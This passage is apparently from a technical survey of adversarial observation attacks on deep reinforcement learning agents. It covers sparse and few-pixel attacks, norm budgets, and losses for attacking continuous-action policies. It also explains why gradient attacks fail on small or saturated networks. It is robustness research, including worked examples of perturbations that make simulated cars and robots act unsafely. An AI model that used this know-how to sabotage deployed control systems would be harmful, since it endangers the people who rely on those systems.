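The matched budgets give the ℓ1 attack the largest first-order gain on every frame, so its success is expected. The experiment confirms that this larger gain also leads to a larger drop in return. That was not certain, because changing a pixel from black to white goes far outside the region where the linear approximation is most reliable. The experiment does not show that concentrating a perturbation makes it more harmful in itself. Testing that would require another comparison, for example with all three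 perturbations scaled to the same geometric length.

The ranking of the algorithms is harder to interpret, because the attack temperature of 1 is arbitrary for a DQN's Q-values but matches how A3C and TRPO agents compute their action probabilities. The DQNs are still vulnerable, since the attacks on them worked. An unsuitable temperature can only weaken an attack, so it cannot explain why the DQNs lost more than the other agents.

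The greater resistance of the A3C and TRPO agents is less certain. The attacks did less damage to these agents, but saturation or some other fault may have weakened the attacks. Huang and colleagues did not vary the temperature or try a loss without a softmax. They also used only one to three policies per combination, so chance differences between training runs could also affect the ranking.

### Attacks that change only a few inputs

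The ℓ1 attack changes few inputs as a side effect of limiting the total change. Other attacks directly limit the number of changed inputs, which is often called the ℓ0 "norm". It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the number of inputs it changes.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It is a targeted attack, and it repeats three steps:

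1. Compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the network's outputs changes with each input.
2. Use the Jacobian to give every input a saliency score for the target action.
3. Change the input with the highest score by a fixed amount.

The attack stops when the network chooses the target or when the perturbation reaches its size limit.

An input scores above zero only if raising it increases the target's output and lowers the sum of all the other outputs. Its score is then the product of these two rates of change. A second version of the score finds inputs to lower instead. On images, the attack picks pixels in pairs, because few pixels meet both conditions alone. For example, one pixel might raise the target's output strongly but also raise the others slightly, while a second lowers the others strongly but also lowers the target's output slightly. Together they meet both conditions,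 because their combined effect is to raise the target's output and lower the sum of the others.

The small robot from earlier shows how JSMA differs from FGSM. Its logits are 4x₁ for "forward", 4x₂ for "left" and −4x₂ for "right", and it observes (0.3, 0.05). To make it turn left, JSMA raises x₂, which raises the logit for "left" and lowers the one for "right". It ignores x₁ because x₁ has no effect on the target's logit, even though lowering x₁ would reduce the logit for "forward" as fast as raising x₂ increases the one for "left". JSMA has to move x₂ by more than 0.25 to change the action, whereas FGSM splits the same total change between the two inputs, moving each by more than 0.125.

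*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reports that, on a classifier of handwritten digits, JSMA produced the chosen wrong label 97% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The version in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues changes the two most influential inputs at each iteration. The spacecraft's state has only eight numbers, so a single iteration changes a quarter of them, which is much less sparse than the attack on digits.

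A few-pixel attack fixes in advance how many pixels the attacker can change. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker change between one and ten pixels of an Atari frame to any valid brightness. It searches for the perturbation with a genetic algorithm and uses no gradient. The algorithm keeps a population of ten candidate perturbations, combines and mutates the best, and queries the policy up to 400 times per frame. It optimizes the margin loss, computed on the action probabilities.

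One attack was tested on DQN, PPO and two other kinds of agent across six games, and it altered only frames where the policy was more confident than average. In Breakout, changing one pixel out of 7,056 cut the return by more than half for all four kinds of agent. In most games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to defeat the policies almost completely, and changing two pixels took a DQN on Qbert from 10,000 points to 0. With a stricter confidence threshold, the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames per episode of Breakout, and the DQN's return fell from 224 to 13.7.

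These results are better evidence for the power of sparse changes than the comparison at matched budgets. A one-pixel perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of at most 1, or 4 if the pixel changes in all four stacked frames, whereas the ℓ1 attacker of Huang and colleagues has a budget of 28 at ε = 0.001. But its ℓ∞ norm can be close to 1, far above the limit in a typical ℓ∞ test. A policy that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/255 may therefore still fail when one pixel changes.

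Korkmaz's measurements suggest that this gap deserves testing. She blanked out each pixel in turn and recorded how much Q-value the agent lost if its action changed as a result. She then divided the ℓ1 norm of the resulting map by its ℓ2 norm. If m pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, this ratio would be √m. In Pong, it was 49.8 for an ordinary agent, equivalent to about 2,500 pixels, and 1.95 for an agent trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, equivalent to about four. The ratio was also lower for the agents trained this way in the other three games.

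So the sensitivity that remained after robust training was concentrated in fewer pixels. The ratio does not measure the overall size of the losses, so it does not show that the robustly trained agent is easier to fool by changing those pixels. Running a few-pixel attack on both agents would test that.

### Which norms do current evaluations use?

Most evaluations use ℓ∞, and many take their budgets from earlier work. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues allowed one grey level (1/255) on Atari and a different budget for each robot task, from 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d to 1.5 for a reaching arm. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still uses 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, so that its results stay comparable with earlier ones. Keeping the same budget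 makes sense within each task, but 0.15 on one robot is not necessarily twice as severe as 0.075 on another. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often choose such budgets by trial and error, without tying them to any particular loss of performance.

The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues uses ℓ∞ for discrete actions and ℓ2 for continuous ones, with the same values of ε for both. If the ℓ2 limit is ε itself, without the factor √d, the continuous-action agents face a weaker attack. With eight inputs, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.05 spread evenly changes each input by only 0.018. However, the benchmark's formula for FGSM is a sign step, which would have an ℓ2 length of 0.14 at ε = 0.05. Its scores for DQN and SAC at the same ε may therefore reflect different attack strengths as well as different policies.

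In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) use the ℓ2 norm on HalfCheetah. Their attacker divides a gradient by its length and moves the observation a chosen distance along it. Their best results come from training with a nominal limit of 0.3 and occasional stronger attacks of up to 0.5.

An ℓ2 limit of 0.3 can allow a stronger or weaker attack than the ℓ∞ limit of 0.15 that Andam and colleagues use for the same robot, even if both groups scaled the inputs in the same way. The ℓ2 limit lets the attacker move a single input by 0.3, while the ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker move all 17 inputs by 0.15 each, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.62. To first order, the gains are 0.3‖g‖₂ and 0.15‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient. If the gradient is spread evenly over m inputs and is zero elsewhere, the ℓ2 attack is stronger when m is below 4 and the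 ℓ∞ attack when m is above 4.

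## How are policies with continuous actions attacked?

A policy that outputs torques or steering angles has no second-ranked action for the attacker to promote, so the attacker has to decide which changes to the action count as damage and write a loss for them. The most obvious loss is the distance between the clean and perturbed actions. Its gradient is zero at the true observation, so FGSM changes nothing, even if the policy is easy to disturb.

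### Three losses

Let x be the true observation, x′ the observation the policy receives, and μ(x) the policy's action. For a PPO agent, μ(x) is the mean of the Gaussian from which the agent samples its action.

The first loss is the action distance, which the attacker increases:

D(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − μ(x)‖².

Zhang and colleagues use a version of it in their maximal action difference (MAD) attack. They maximise the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the clean and the perturbed action distributions. If each action coordinate i has a fixed standard deviation σᵢ, the KL divergence is

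KL(x′) = ½ × the sum, over every i, of (μᵢ(x′) − μᵢ(x))²/σᵢ².

This is a weighted squared distance. A shift of 0.1 in a torque with σ = 0.1 counts 25 times as much as the same shift in a torque with σ = 0.5. For DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, every σᵢ is set to 1.

They justify the attack with a theorem that the fall in return is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance (another measure of difference, between 0 and 1) that a perturbation can cause between the two action distributions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, a large change in the actions may still do no harm.

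The second loss uses a critic that estimates Q-values, such as DDPG's. The attacker looks for an observation that makes the policy choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state:

C(x′) = −Q(x, μ(x′)).

The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagating from the critic's output to the action, then through the actor to the observation. The critic must still receive the unperturbed observation x, because the attack changes only what the actor observes, not the state of the environment.

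The third loss measures the distance to a target action t, and the attacker decreases it:

T(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − t‖².

Suppose a policy with one input and one action, μ(s) = 2s, is at s = 0.5, so the clean action is 1. Suppose also that σ = 1, the critic's estimate falls by 3 for each unit increase in the action, and the target action is 2.

| Loss | Formula for this policy | Gradient at s′ = 0.5 | FGSM moves s |
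|---|---|---|---|
| Action distance (KL) | 2(s′ − 0.5)² | 0 | nowhere |
| Critic | −Q(0.5, 2s′) | 6 | up |
| Target action | (2s′ − 2)² | −4 | up |

A target loss has a nonzero gradient as long as the target differs from the clean action and the policy responds to its input. The attacker still has to pick the target, and some attackers train a second network to do so. A simpler method is to target the highest and lowest value of each action coordinate in turn, much as an attacker would target each alternative action of a discrete policy. HalfCheetah has six torques, so this takes 12 runs.

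An attack needs small steps to reach a nearby target. If the target is 1.05 and ε = 0.1, a full FGSM step moves the action from 1 to 1.2, further from the target than it started. Schott and colleagues use this overshoot in one of their attacks. They draw a random target within 0.00005 of the clean action in each coordinate, then take a step of fixed length. The target is so close that it only determines the random direction in which the attack pushes the action.

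### Why the action distance has no gradient at the start

The gradient of the KL divergence is

∇KL(x′) = the sum, over every i, of (μᵢ(x′) − μᵢ(x))/σᵢ² × ∇μᵢ(x′).

At x′ = x, every difference μᵢ(x′) − μᵢ(x) is zero, so the gradient is zero for every network, however fragile. Unlike with saturation, the gradient is zero even in exact arithmetic, so higher precision and rescaling do not help.

Any smooth measure of the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs, including the KL divergence between two softmax outputs, has the same problem because its minimum is at the clean observation. The own-label cross-entropy for discrete actions avoids the problem because its target is a single action, not the clean output.

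Using the distance instead of its square does not help, because the distance is not differentiable at the clean observation. Automatic differentiation returns either zero or NaN there, depending on how the program computes the distance.

PGD also fails if it starts from the clean observation. The gradient there is zero, so the first step leaves the observation unchanged, and every later step repeats the same calculation. An evaluator would then record no change in the actions and no fall in return. When FGSM and PGD give different results on a continuous policy, as they did for SAC agents in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, the loss and starting point of each attack are among the first things to check.

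### Three ways to leave the starting point

A random start moves the observation slightly before the attacker computes the first gradient. The table shows one FGSM step for μ(s) = 2s with ε = 0.1, with the perturbed observation clipped to within 0.1 of the true one.

| Starting point | Gradient of the KL | Observation after the step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.501 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
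| 0.499 | −0.004 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A random start displaced by only 0.001 is enough for FGSM to reach the largest possible change in the action. The random start also determines whether the action rises or falls. Both changes have the same KL divergence, even though one may tip a robot over and the other may have no effect.

Langevin noise adds a random displacement at every step. Zhang and colleagues use it in an algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), with the update

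xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + η∇KL(xᵏ) + √(2η/β) ξ).

Here η is the step size, ξ is a fresh set of standard normal random numbers, and β controls the amount of noise. The gradient is zero at the starting observation, so the first step is only noise. From the second step on, the gradient pushes the observation further from where it started.

This update uses the gradient instead of its sign, so it can be slow. For μ(s) = 2s, the gradient is four times the current displacement. With η = 0.01, each step makes the displacement only 4% larger, apart from the noise. An initial displacement of 0.001 would grow to about 0.0015 in ten steps and take about 117 steps to reach 0.1.

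Power iteration tries to find the direction in which the policy is most sensitive. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, adapt it from earlier work on image classifiers:

1. Draw a random direction d, with one normal random number per input.
2. Move the true observation by a very small multiple of d, such as 0.001d, and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there.
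3. Replace d with the sign of this gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if desired, then move the true observation by εd.

This works because the KL divergence is nearly quadratic close to the clean observation. Its gradient there is proportional to Hd, where H is a matrix built from the gradients of the policy's actions. Multiplying by H stretches d most along the directions that change the actions most. The multiple in step 2 must not be too small, since at 10⁻⁸ a 32-bit program would often compute identical actions for the two observations.

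With one action and a linear policy, a single iteration gives the best perturbation for almost any random direction d. With several actions, the result can depend on d. Suppose the first action is x₁ + x₂, the second is 2x₁ − 2x₂, and both have σ = 1. The perturbation (ε, −ε) moves only the second action, by 4ε, for a KL divergence of 8ε², while (ε, ε) moves only the first, by 2ε, for a KL divergence of 2ε².

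At a displacement (d₁, d₂), the gradient is (5d₁ − 3d₂, 5d₂ − 3d₁). If the displacement is (1, 0.5), the gradient's signs are (+, −), which give the stronger perturbation. If it is (1, 0.8), the signs are (+, +), which give the weaker one, and more iterations do not help because the gradient at (1, 1) has the same signs.

PGD with small steps has the same problem, and 20% of the starting points in the allowed square lead it to one of the two weaker corners. Three independent random starts would all miss the stronger perturbation less than 1% of the time, so random restarts are useful even after the attack has a nonzero gradient.

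### A noise-scaling error in reused code

Andam and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the original code for SA-Reg, a 2020 defence by Zhang and colleagues, scaled the Langevin noise wrongly. SA-Reg trains a policy to keep its actions stable under perturbation. At each update, it searches for the perturbation that changes the action distribution most and penalises the network for that change, so the penalty is too small if the search fails.

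The error matters most when the budget is small. Training starts with a budget near zero and raises it gradually, and the step size is the current budget divided by the number of steps. According to Andam and colleagues, SGLD was nearly the same as ordinary gradient ascent in the early stages, and ordinary gradient ascent cannot leave the clean observation.

Their explanation suggests that the code multiplied the noise by the step size an extra time. Suppose the current budget is 0.001, the search takes ten steps of size 0.0001, and β is 10,000. The noise at each step should have a standard deviation of about 0.00014, or 14% of the budget. An extra factor of 0.0001 would shrink it to 0.000000014. Rounding to 32 bits usually erases a number that small when it is added to an input of 1.

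Later projects copied the error because they built on the same code. SA-ATLA, a defence that trains an agent and an attacker in turn, extends the 2020 code, and a later defence called WocaR-RL extends SA-ATLA. Andam and colleagues also criticise these projects for putting several defences and the code for attacking them in one file. They wrote a new library with a separate file for each method and used it for a large evaluation against learned adversaries.

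One comparison covered three ways of estimating the largest KL divergence while training a policy: convex relaxation, SGLD and power iteration. Convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds to compute a limit on how far the actions can move. SGLD's estimates after ten steps were far below those from convex relaxation, while power iteration came closer even with a single iteration.

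The result is good evidence that power iteration searches better than SGLD, because both searches find real perturbations and the better search is the one that finds a larger KL divergence. It doesn't show how far either search fell short of the true maximum, because the upper bound from convex relaxation can be well above that maximum, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling error, which would require running SGLD with both versions of the noise.

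Some results obtained with SGLD still hold despite the error. For all three robots in Zhang and colleagues' table, PPO agents trained with SGLD had higher returns under the strongest attack than agents trained with convex relaxation: 1,403 against 1,224 on Hopper, 2,468 against 2,076 on Walker2d, and 6,074 against 4,690 on Humanoid. A defence can evidently work with a poor search, although correct noise might have made these agents even better.

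The MAD attack is also less sensitive to such an error than the training method is. In the published procedure, the attacker adds the noise to the gradient and then takes the sign of the sum. The gradient is zero at the clean observation, so the signs of the noise determine the first step, which has its full size however small the noise is.

### How much damage does the MAD attack do?

Zhang and colleagues tested it on ordinary PPO agents that control simulated robots. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes. The "state value" attack searches for an observation to which the critic assigns a low value, and the Robust Sarsa attack uses a critic trained specifically for the attack.

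| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| State value | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, MAD lowered the return by only 3%, about as much as random noise, while Robust Sarsa lowered it by 80% within the same budget. An evaluator who had tried only the first three attacks might have called this agent robust.

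MAD can also be stronger than Robust Sarsa. In *SA DDPG*, the guide to their code for DDPG agents, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the ordinary agent's return on Ant, a four-legged robot, falls from about 1,500 to below 200 under MAD, and to between 200 and 300 under Robust Sarsa. An attack that combines the two losses lowers it to about 150. The combination needs a suitable weight, because Q-values grow with the size of the rewards and can easily outweigh the action distance.

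Moving the action as far as possible may not cause the kind of damage the attacker wants. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked agents trained to earn rewards while keeping a separate safety cost low. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast but incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a boundary. MAD reduced the agents' rewards but did not raise their safety costs, probably because it kept them out of risky situations. In a task that required driving in a circle, random noise harmed safety more than MAD did.

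An attacker can use a critic to target safety directly. Liu and colleagues trained one critic for reward and another for cost, then backpropagated through each to the observation. With ε = 0.05, maximising the predicted cost raised the fast-driving car's cost from 0.16 to 184 per episode. Maximising the predicted reward had the same effect, because the car earned more reward by breaking the speed limit. Its reward rose from 561 to 625 under both attacks, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement.

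### When the critic's gradient misleads

A critic-based attack depends on how accurate the critic is. During training, the critic learns mostly from actions the agent took, which lie close to the actions the actor prefers. An attacker needs value estimates for quite different actions, where the critic had little training data and may be wrong.

The attack faces a second difficulty even if the critic is accurate. DDPG trains its actor to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and SAC does nearly the same but also rewards randomness. If the best action lies strictly inside the allowed range, the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the action is zero there. The attacker's gradient contains this gradient as a factor, so successful training drives the attacker's gradient towards zero. In practice, training never quite reaches the peak, and the small remaining error determines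 the direction of the attack.

In the earlier example, μ(s) = 2s at s = 0.5 gives a clean action of 1. If the critic's estimate peaks at an action of 1.02, an attacker following its gradient lowers the action, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 brings it to 0.8. But if the robot falls whenever the action exceeds 1.1, and the critic's training data included no such falls, the attack moves the action in the wrong direction, because raising it to 1.2 would have ended the episode. Random starts do not solve this problem if the attacker uses the same critic to choose among the results. The attacker needs a better critic or has to try both perturbations in the environment.

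An attack can also use the wrong formula. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier critic-based attack differentiated Q(x′, μ(x′)), which gives the altered observation to the critic as well as to the actor. Such an attack partly looks for observations that resemble bad situations. A car shown a picture of a cliff may brake, which is a good action at a cliff and usually harmless on an open road. They report that keeping the critic's observation fixed made the attack more successful.

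PPO poses a related problem because its critic estimates the value of a state, not of an action. Minimising the state value at x′ again finds an observation to which the critic gives a low value, but ignores the action the policy takes in response. This attack, listed as "state value" in the table, had almost no effect on Walker2d and Humanoid.

Robust Sarsa avoids these faults by training a new critic for the finished policy. The attacker runs the policy without perturbations, records its actions and rewards, and fits Q-values to them. A second term in the training loss penalises large changes in the critic's estimate when the action changes only slightly. The penalty is meant to smooth out meaningless variation in the estimates, which would otherwise give the attack a bad direction.

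The penalty can decide whether the attack works. On a DDPG agent that balances a pole, the attack left the return at its maximum of 1,000 when the critic had no penalty, and reduced it to 92 when it did. The policy and the budget were the same, so the first attack failed because the critic was useless, not because the policy was robust. Across eight comparisons on ordinary PPO and DDPG agents, the penalty made the attack stronger in five and weaker in three. Zhang and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and kept the most damaging, which biases the comparison in favour of using a penalty. Their code guide recommends scanning over settings and gives an example with 30 combinations. The evaluator should report the lowest return from the scan.

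### Reward-preserving attacks

In January 2026, Schott and colleagues used the critic-through-actor gradient to train more robust agents. Training against attacks that are too strong can prevent an agent from learning. Zhang and colleagues had seen this with PPO agents on Hopper. When tested without an attack, agents trained with half of their steps under attack reached a return of only 174, and agents trained with every step under attack reached about 6.

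A reward-preserving attack adjusts its strength to the agent's state. The designer picks a number α between 0 and 1, and the attack must leave the agent able to achieve at least the worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. For example, if the agent can expect a return of 10,000 from a given state without an attack and 2,000 under the strongest allowed attack, then with α = 0.6 it must still be able to achieve an expected return of at least 2,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 6,800. This might allow only a tiny perturbation when the agent is on a narrow bridge, but a much larger one on open ground.

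The method chooses the direction and the size of the perturbation separately. For the direction, it uses the critic-through-actor gradient. For the size, η, it trains further networks to estimate the return at different values of η. At each step it does the following:

1. Estimate the return with no attack and with an attack of the nominal maximum size, 0.3, and compute the required return from α.
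2. Test 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and find the largest that keeps the estimate above the required return.
3. Draw the actual size at random, so that 99% of the draws fall below this limit, and cut off any draw above 0.5.

Most attacks are mild because the random draw follows an exponential distribution, whose average here is about 22% of the limit from step 2. The occasional large draws supply the data about strong attacks that the networks' estimates require.

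The ideal definition refers to the best policy for each attack, which nobody can compute for a complex robot. Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. The guarantee is therefore an estimate that depends on this copy and the accuracy of the networks.

They tested the method on HalfCheetah with a SAC agent already trained for 20 million steps. With the agent held fixed, a smaller α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then trained agents for another 30 million steps under attack, with three runs per setting, and tested them at perturbation lengths from 0 to 0.2. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the range, and α = 0.6 was best.

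Agents trained at a fixed perturbation size did well mainly at that size. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random were more broadly robust, but they still earned less than the agent trained with α = 0.6, both with and without an attack. Tests with random perturbations and with the near-target attack gave similar results, although agents trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size.

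These results support adapting the attack's size during training, but they are weaker evidence of robustness in general. Both gradient attacks in the tests take a single step, and the critic-based one depends on a gradient that training pushes towards zero. If that gradient points in a poor direction, even a large perturbation does little harm, and the method will then choose larger sizes. PGD with random restarts or a newly trained critic might find perturbations that these tests missed.

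### How limits on the action flatten the gradient

Motors have a maximum torque, so many policies pass the output of their last layer through tanh, a function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. SAC and DDPG commonly do this. If u is the number before the tanh, the action is a = tanh(u), and its derivative with respect to u is 1 − a².

| u | Action | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
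| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |
| above about 9 | rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 |

Every gradient that passes through the action is multiplied by this rate, whichever of the three losses the attacker uses. With one action, a small rate does not affect FGSM. But once u is above about 9, a 32-bit program computes the rate as exactly zero and the attack stops.

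Suppose u = 40x and the true observation is x = 0.25, so that u = 10 and the motor pushes at full strength. The gradient is zero, so FGSM does not change x. With ε = 0.3, an attacker could still lower x to −0.05, which makes u = −2 and the action −0.96, an almost complete reversal. With ε = 0.1, u cannot fall below 6 and the action stays above 0.9999, so the policy is robust to this smaller budget at this observation. FGSM gets the same zero gradient in both cases.

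When a policy outputs several actions, tanh also changes how much each one influences the attack. If one torque has u = 3 and another has u = 0, the first has about a hundredth of the second's weight in the critic's gradient, other things being equal. Near the clean observation, it has about a ten-thousandth of the second's weight in the gradient of the action distance, because the slope of tanh enters twice. The attack then mainly changes the torque that is easy to move, even if reversing the other one would do more damage.

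A critic-based attack is therefore likely to have a small gradient even if the best action is at the limit, because the tanh is flat there, although the critic's estimate may still be steep.

The attacker can avoid the flat part by computing the loss on u, much as the margin loss avoids the softmax. A target loss works better here than a distance loss. A distance loss increases equally whether u rises from 10 to 12 or falls from 10 to 8, but raising u leaves the motor at full strength. A target of −1 for u pushes it down from the start. The attacker should then check the result on the real action, since even a large change in u may leave the action unchanged.

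Many PPO implementations clip the action to its limits just before it reaches the environment, instead of using tanh. If the limit is 1 and the policy's mean is 1.8, MAD can raise the mean to 2.4, which produces a large KL divergence but barely changes the motor's average behaviour. The evaluator should therefore measure the change in the clipped action.

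## When do gradient attacks become unreliable on small networks?

Agents for simple control tasks often have fewer than 30 inputs and only a few small hidden layers (the layers between input and output). A gradient attack on such an agent may do little damage for any of three reasons, which are easy to confuse. First, a small number of inputs limits how far any attack can push the output, even though the gradient is correct. Second, a small number of hidden units can make the gradient zero or misleading. Third, a weak policy may hardly respond to its input, whatever the network's size.

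### Few inputs

If a linear score has d inputs and all the weights have the same size m, FGSM shifts the score by εmd. Noise that moves each input up or down by ε at random shifts the score by εm times a sum of d random signs, which mostly cancel. For large d, the average size of that sum is √(2d/π), so FGSM's shift is larger by a factor of

d/√(2d/π) = √(πd/2) ≈ 1.25√d.

The table gives this factor for several tasks, using exact values where d is small. In MountainCar a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, in CartPole a cart balances a pole, in LunarLander a spacecraft has to land, and in highway-v0 a car drives through traffic.

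| Task | Inputs | FGSM's shift divided by the average noise shift | Chance that the noise equals the FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 4 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2.7 | 1 in 16 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 3.7 | 1 in 256 |
| highway-v0 | 25 | 6.2 | 1 in 34 million |
| Atari | 28,224 | about 210 | practically zero |

Random noise is a weak attack on Atari frames, where Kos and Song needed far stronger noise than FGSM to damage an agent. It is a serious threat to networks with only a handful of inputs, especially if the attacker draws several perturbations and keeps the most damaging one. With two inputs, ten random sign perturbations include the FGSM step 94% of the time.

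This may explain a MountainCar result in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A random-sampling attack did more damage than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, and a different gradient-based attack did more than either. The agent was clearly vulnerable to the other two attacks, so FGSM's weaker result reflects a poor attack rather than a robust agent.

Attacks on networks with few inputs also need a larger perturbation budget ε. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, an attack on an agent with eight inputs needs an ε about 59 times larger than an attack on an Atari agent to shift the score by the same amount. An ε of 0.001 on Atari then corresponds to about 0.06 on LunarLander, and the linear approximation is less reliable over a step that large.

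Gradient attacks can still work very well on networks with few inputs. Everett and colleagues attacked a CartPole DQN with only two layers of four units. One targeted FGSM step per observation, with ε = 0.075, cut its return from the maximum of 200 to 105. Uniform noise of up to 0.5 per input, nearly seven times ε, cut it only to 145.

On MountainCar, Sun and colleagues trained two kinds of adversary against a DQN. PA-AD, which combines a learned target with an FGSM step, reduced the return to −199.45, near the minimum of −200. SA-RL, which learns the perturbation directly, reduced it only to −128 in the same number of training steps. They attribute SA-RL's failure to the task's sparse rewards, which make it hard for an adversary to learn.

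### Few hidden units

Many policies use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An inactive unit, meaning one that outputs zero, contributes nothing to the gradient because small changes to the observation don't change its output. The point where a unit switches on or off is called a kink because the slope of the network's output changes abruptly there.

The table shows four tiny policies with one input x and two actions. Each formula gives the preferred action's logit minus the other's. The attacker tries to push this gap below zero with one FGSM step, using the gap's gradient.

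| Case | Gap | True x and ε | Result of FGSM | Can any allowed x change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive unit | 1 − 10 max(0, x − 0.5) | 0.45, ε = 0.2 | x stays at 0.45, gap stays at 1 | yes, at 0.65 the gap is −0.5 |
| Kink | 10 max(0, x − 0.4) + 10 max(0, 0.4 − x) − 0.25 | 0.5, ε = 0.2 | x moves to 0.3, gap stays at 0.75 | yes, between 0.375 and 0.425 |
| Saturated tanh | 2 tanh(10x) − 0.2 tanh(x) | 0.4, ε = 0.5 | x moves to 0.9, gap falls from 1.92 to 1.86 | yes, at −0.1 the gap is −1.50 |
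| Cancelling units | 0.2 + 10 max(0, x − 0.4) − 10 max(0, x − 0.45) | 0.5, ε = 0.2 | x stays at 0.5, gap stays at 0.7 | no, the gap is never below 0.2 |

PGD also fails with the inactive unit if it starts at the true observation. A random start has a 37.5% chance of landing above 0.5, where the unit is active, so the chance that ten random starts would all fail is less than 1%.

Gradients of exactly zero are mainly a risk in networks with very narrow layers. If each unit were inactive at half of all observations, independently of the others, a layer of four units would be completely inactive at one observation in 16. For a layer of 64, the chance would be about 5 in 10²⁰. In wider layers, a more common problem is that the gradient omits the effect of a few inactive units that a perturbation could activate.

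With the kink, the gradient correctly indicates that lowering x narrows the gap, but the full step goes too far. The slope reverses at 0.4, and the gap is as wide at 0.3 as at 0.5. PGD with steps of 0.03 changes the action on its third step, at x = 0.41.

Saturated tanh units can make gradient attacks fail even in exact arithmetic. At x = 0.4, the first tanh term, which controls the action, has a slope of only 0.03. The second term has little effect on the action, but its slope of −0.17 determines the sign of the gradient, so the attack moves x in the wrong direction. PGD from a random start succeeds about 40% of the time. As with softmax saturation, rounding can also reduce the gradient to zero if the units are saturated enough.

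Kinks occur in large networks too. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) attributes the poor results of ordinary gradient search to the piecewise gradients of deep ReLU networks. Its method also optimises which units are active, and it lowered agents' rewards in the video games FruitBot and CoinRun more than PGD did at budgets of 3/255 and 5/255. A single kink probably matters more in a small network, because each unit accounts for a larger share of the slope.

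### When a larger budget does less damage

In the kink example, FGSM with ε = 0.1 reaches 0.4 and changes the action, but with ε = 0.2 it fails. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as ε grows. If a measured attack does get weaker, it has missed a stronger perturbation within the larger budget.

Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, trained PPO, DDPG, TRPO, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) on five simulated robots and averaged each result over six seeds of 100 episodes. The damage from FGSM and 25-step PGD generally grew with ε but fluctuated, whereas simple perturbations that used no gradient did steadily more damage as their budget grew.

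The fluctuations may not have come from kinks, since a higher loss doesn't always mean a lower return. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should report the lowest return found at any budget up to ε, because an attacker allowed ε could also use a smaller perturbation.

A plateau in return as ε increases can also be misleading. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack on three robots. Hopper's return fell to nearly zero at ε = 0.5, and Walker2d's fell from about 2,000 to 500 at ε = 1 and then levelled off. HalfCheetah still earned about 1,500 at ε = 2. The paper interprets this as a sign that parts of HalfCheetah's network are robust or even "antifragile".

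It seems more likely that the attack failed than that the policy is robust. If the inputs were in their original units, ε = 2 would let the attacker misreport every joint angle by up to 115 degrees. A policy that uses its observations to run could hardly withstand the worst perturbation of that size. An easy check would be to compare the attack with random noise at the same ε.

### Are smaller networks more robust?

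A gradient attack might fail on a small network because the gradient is misleading or because the network has fewer damaging perturbations. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility without gradients in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks of different sizes on the same two tasks and kept only the agents that performed well. They then used formal verification, which can prove statements about every input in a region, to measure how much of the tested input region led to unsafe actions.

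| Hidden layers | Jumping World, unsafe share (%) | Robot navigation, unsafe share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 units | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
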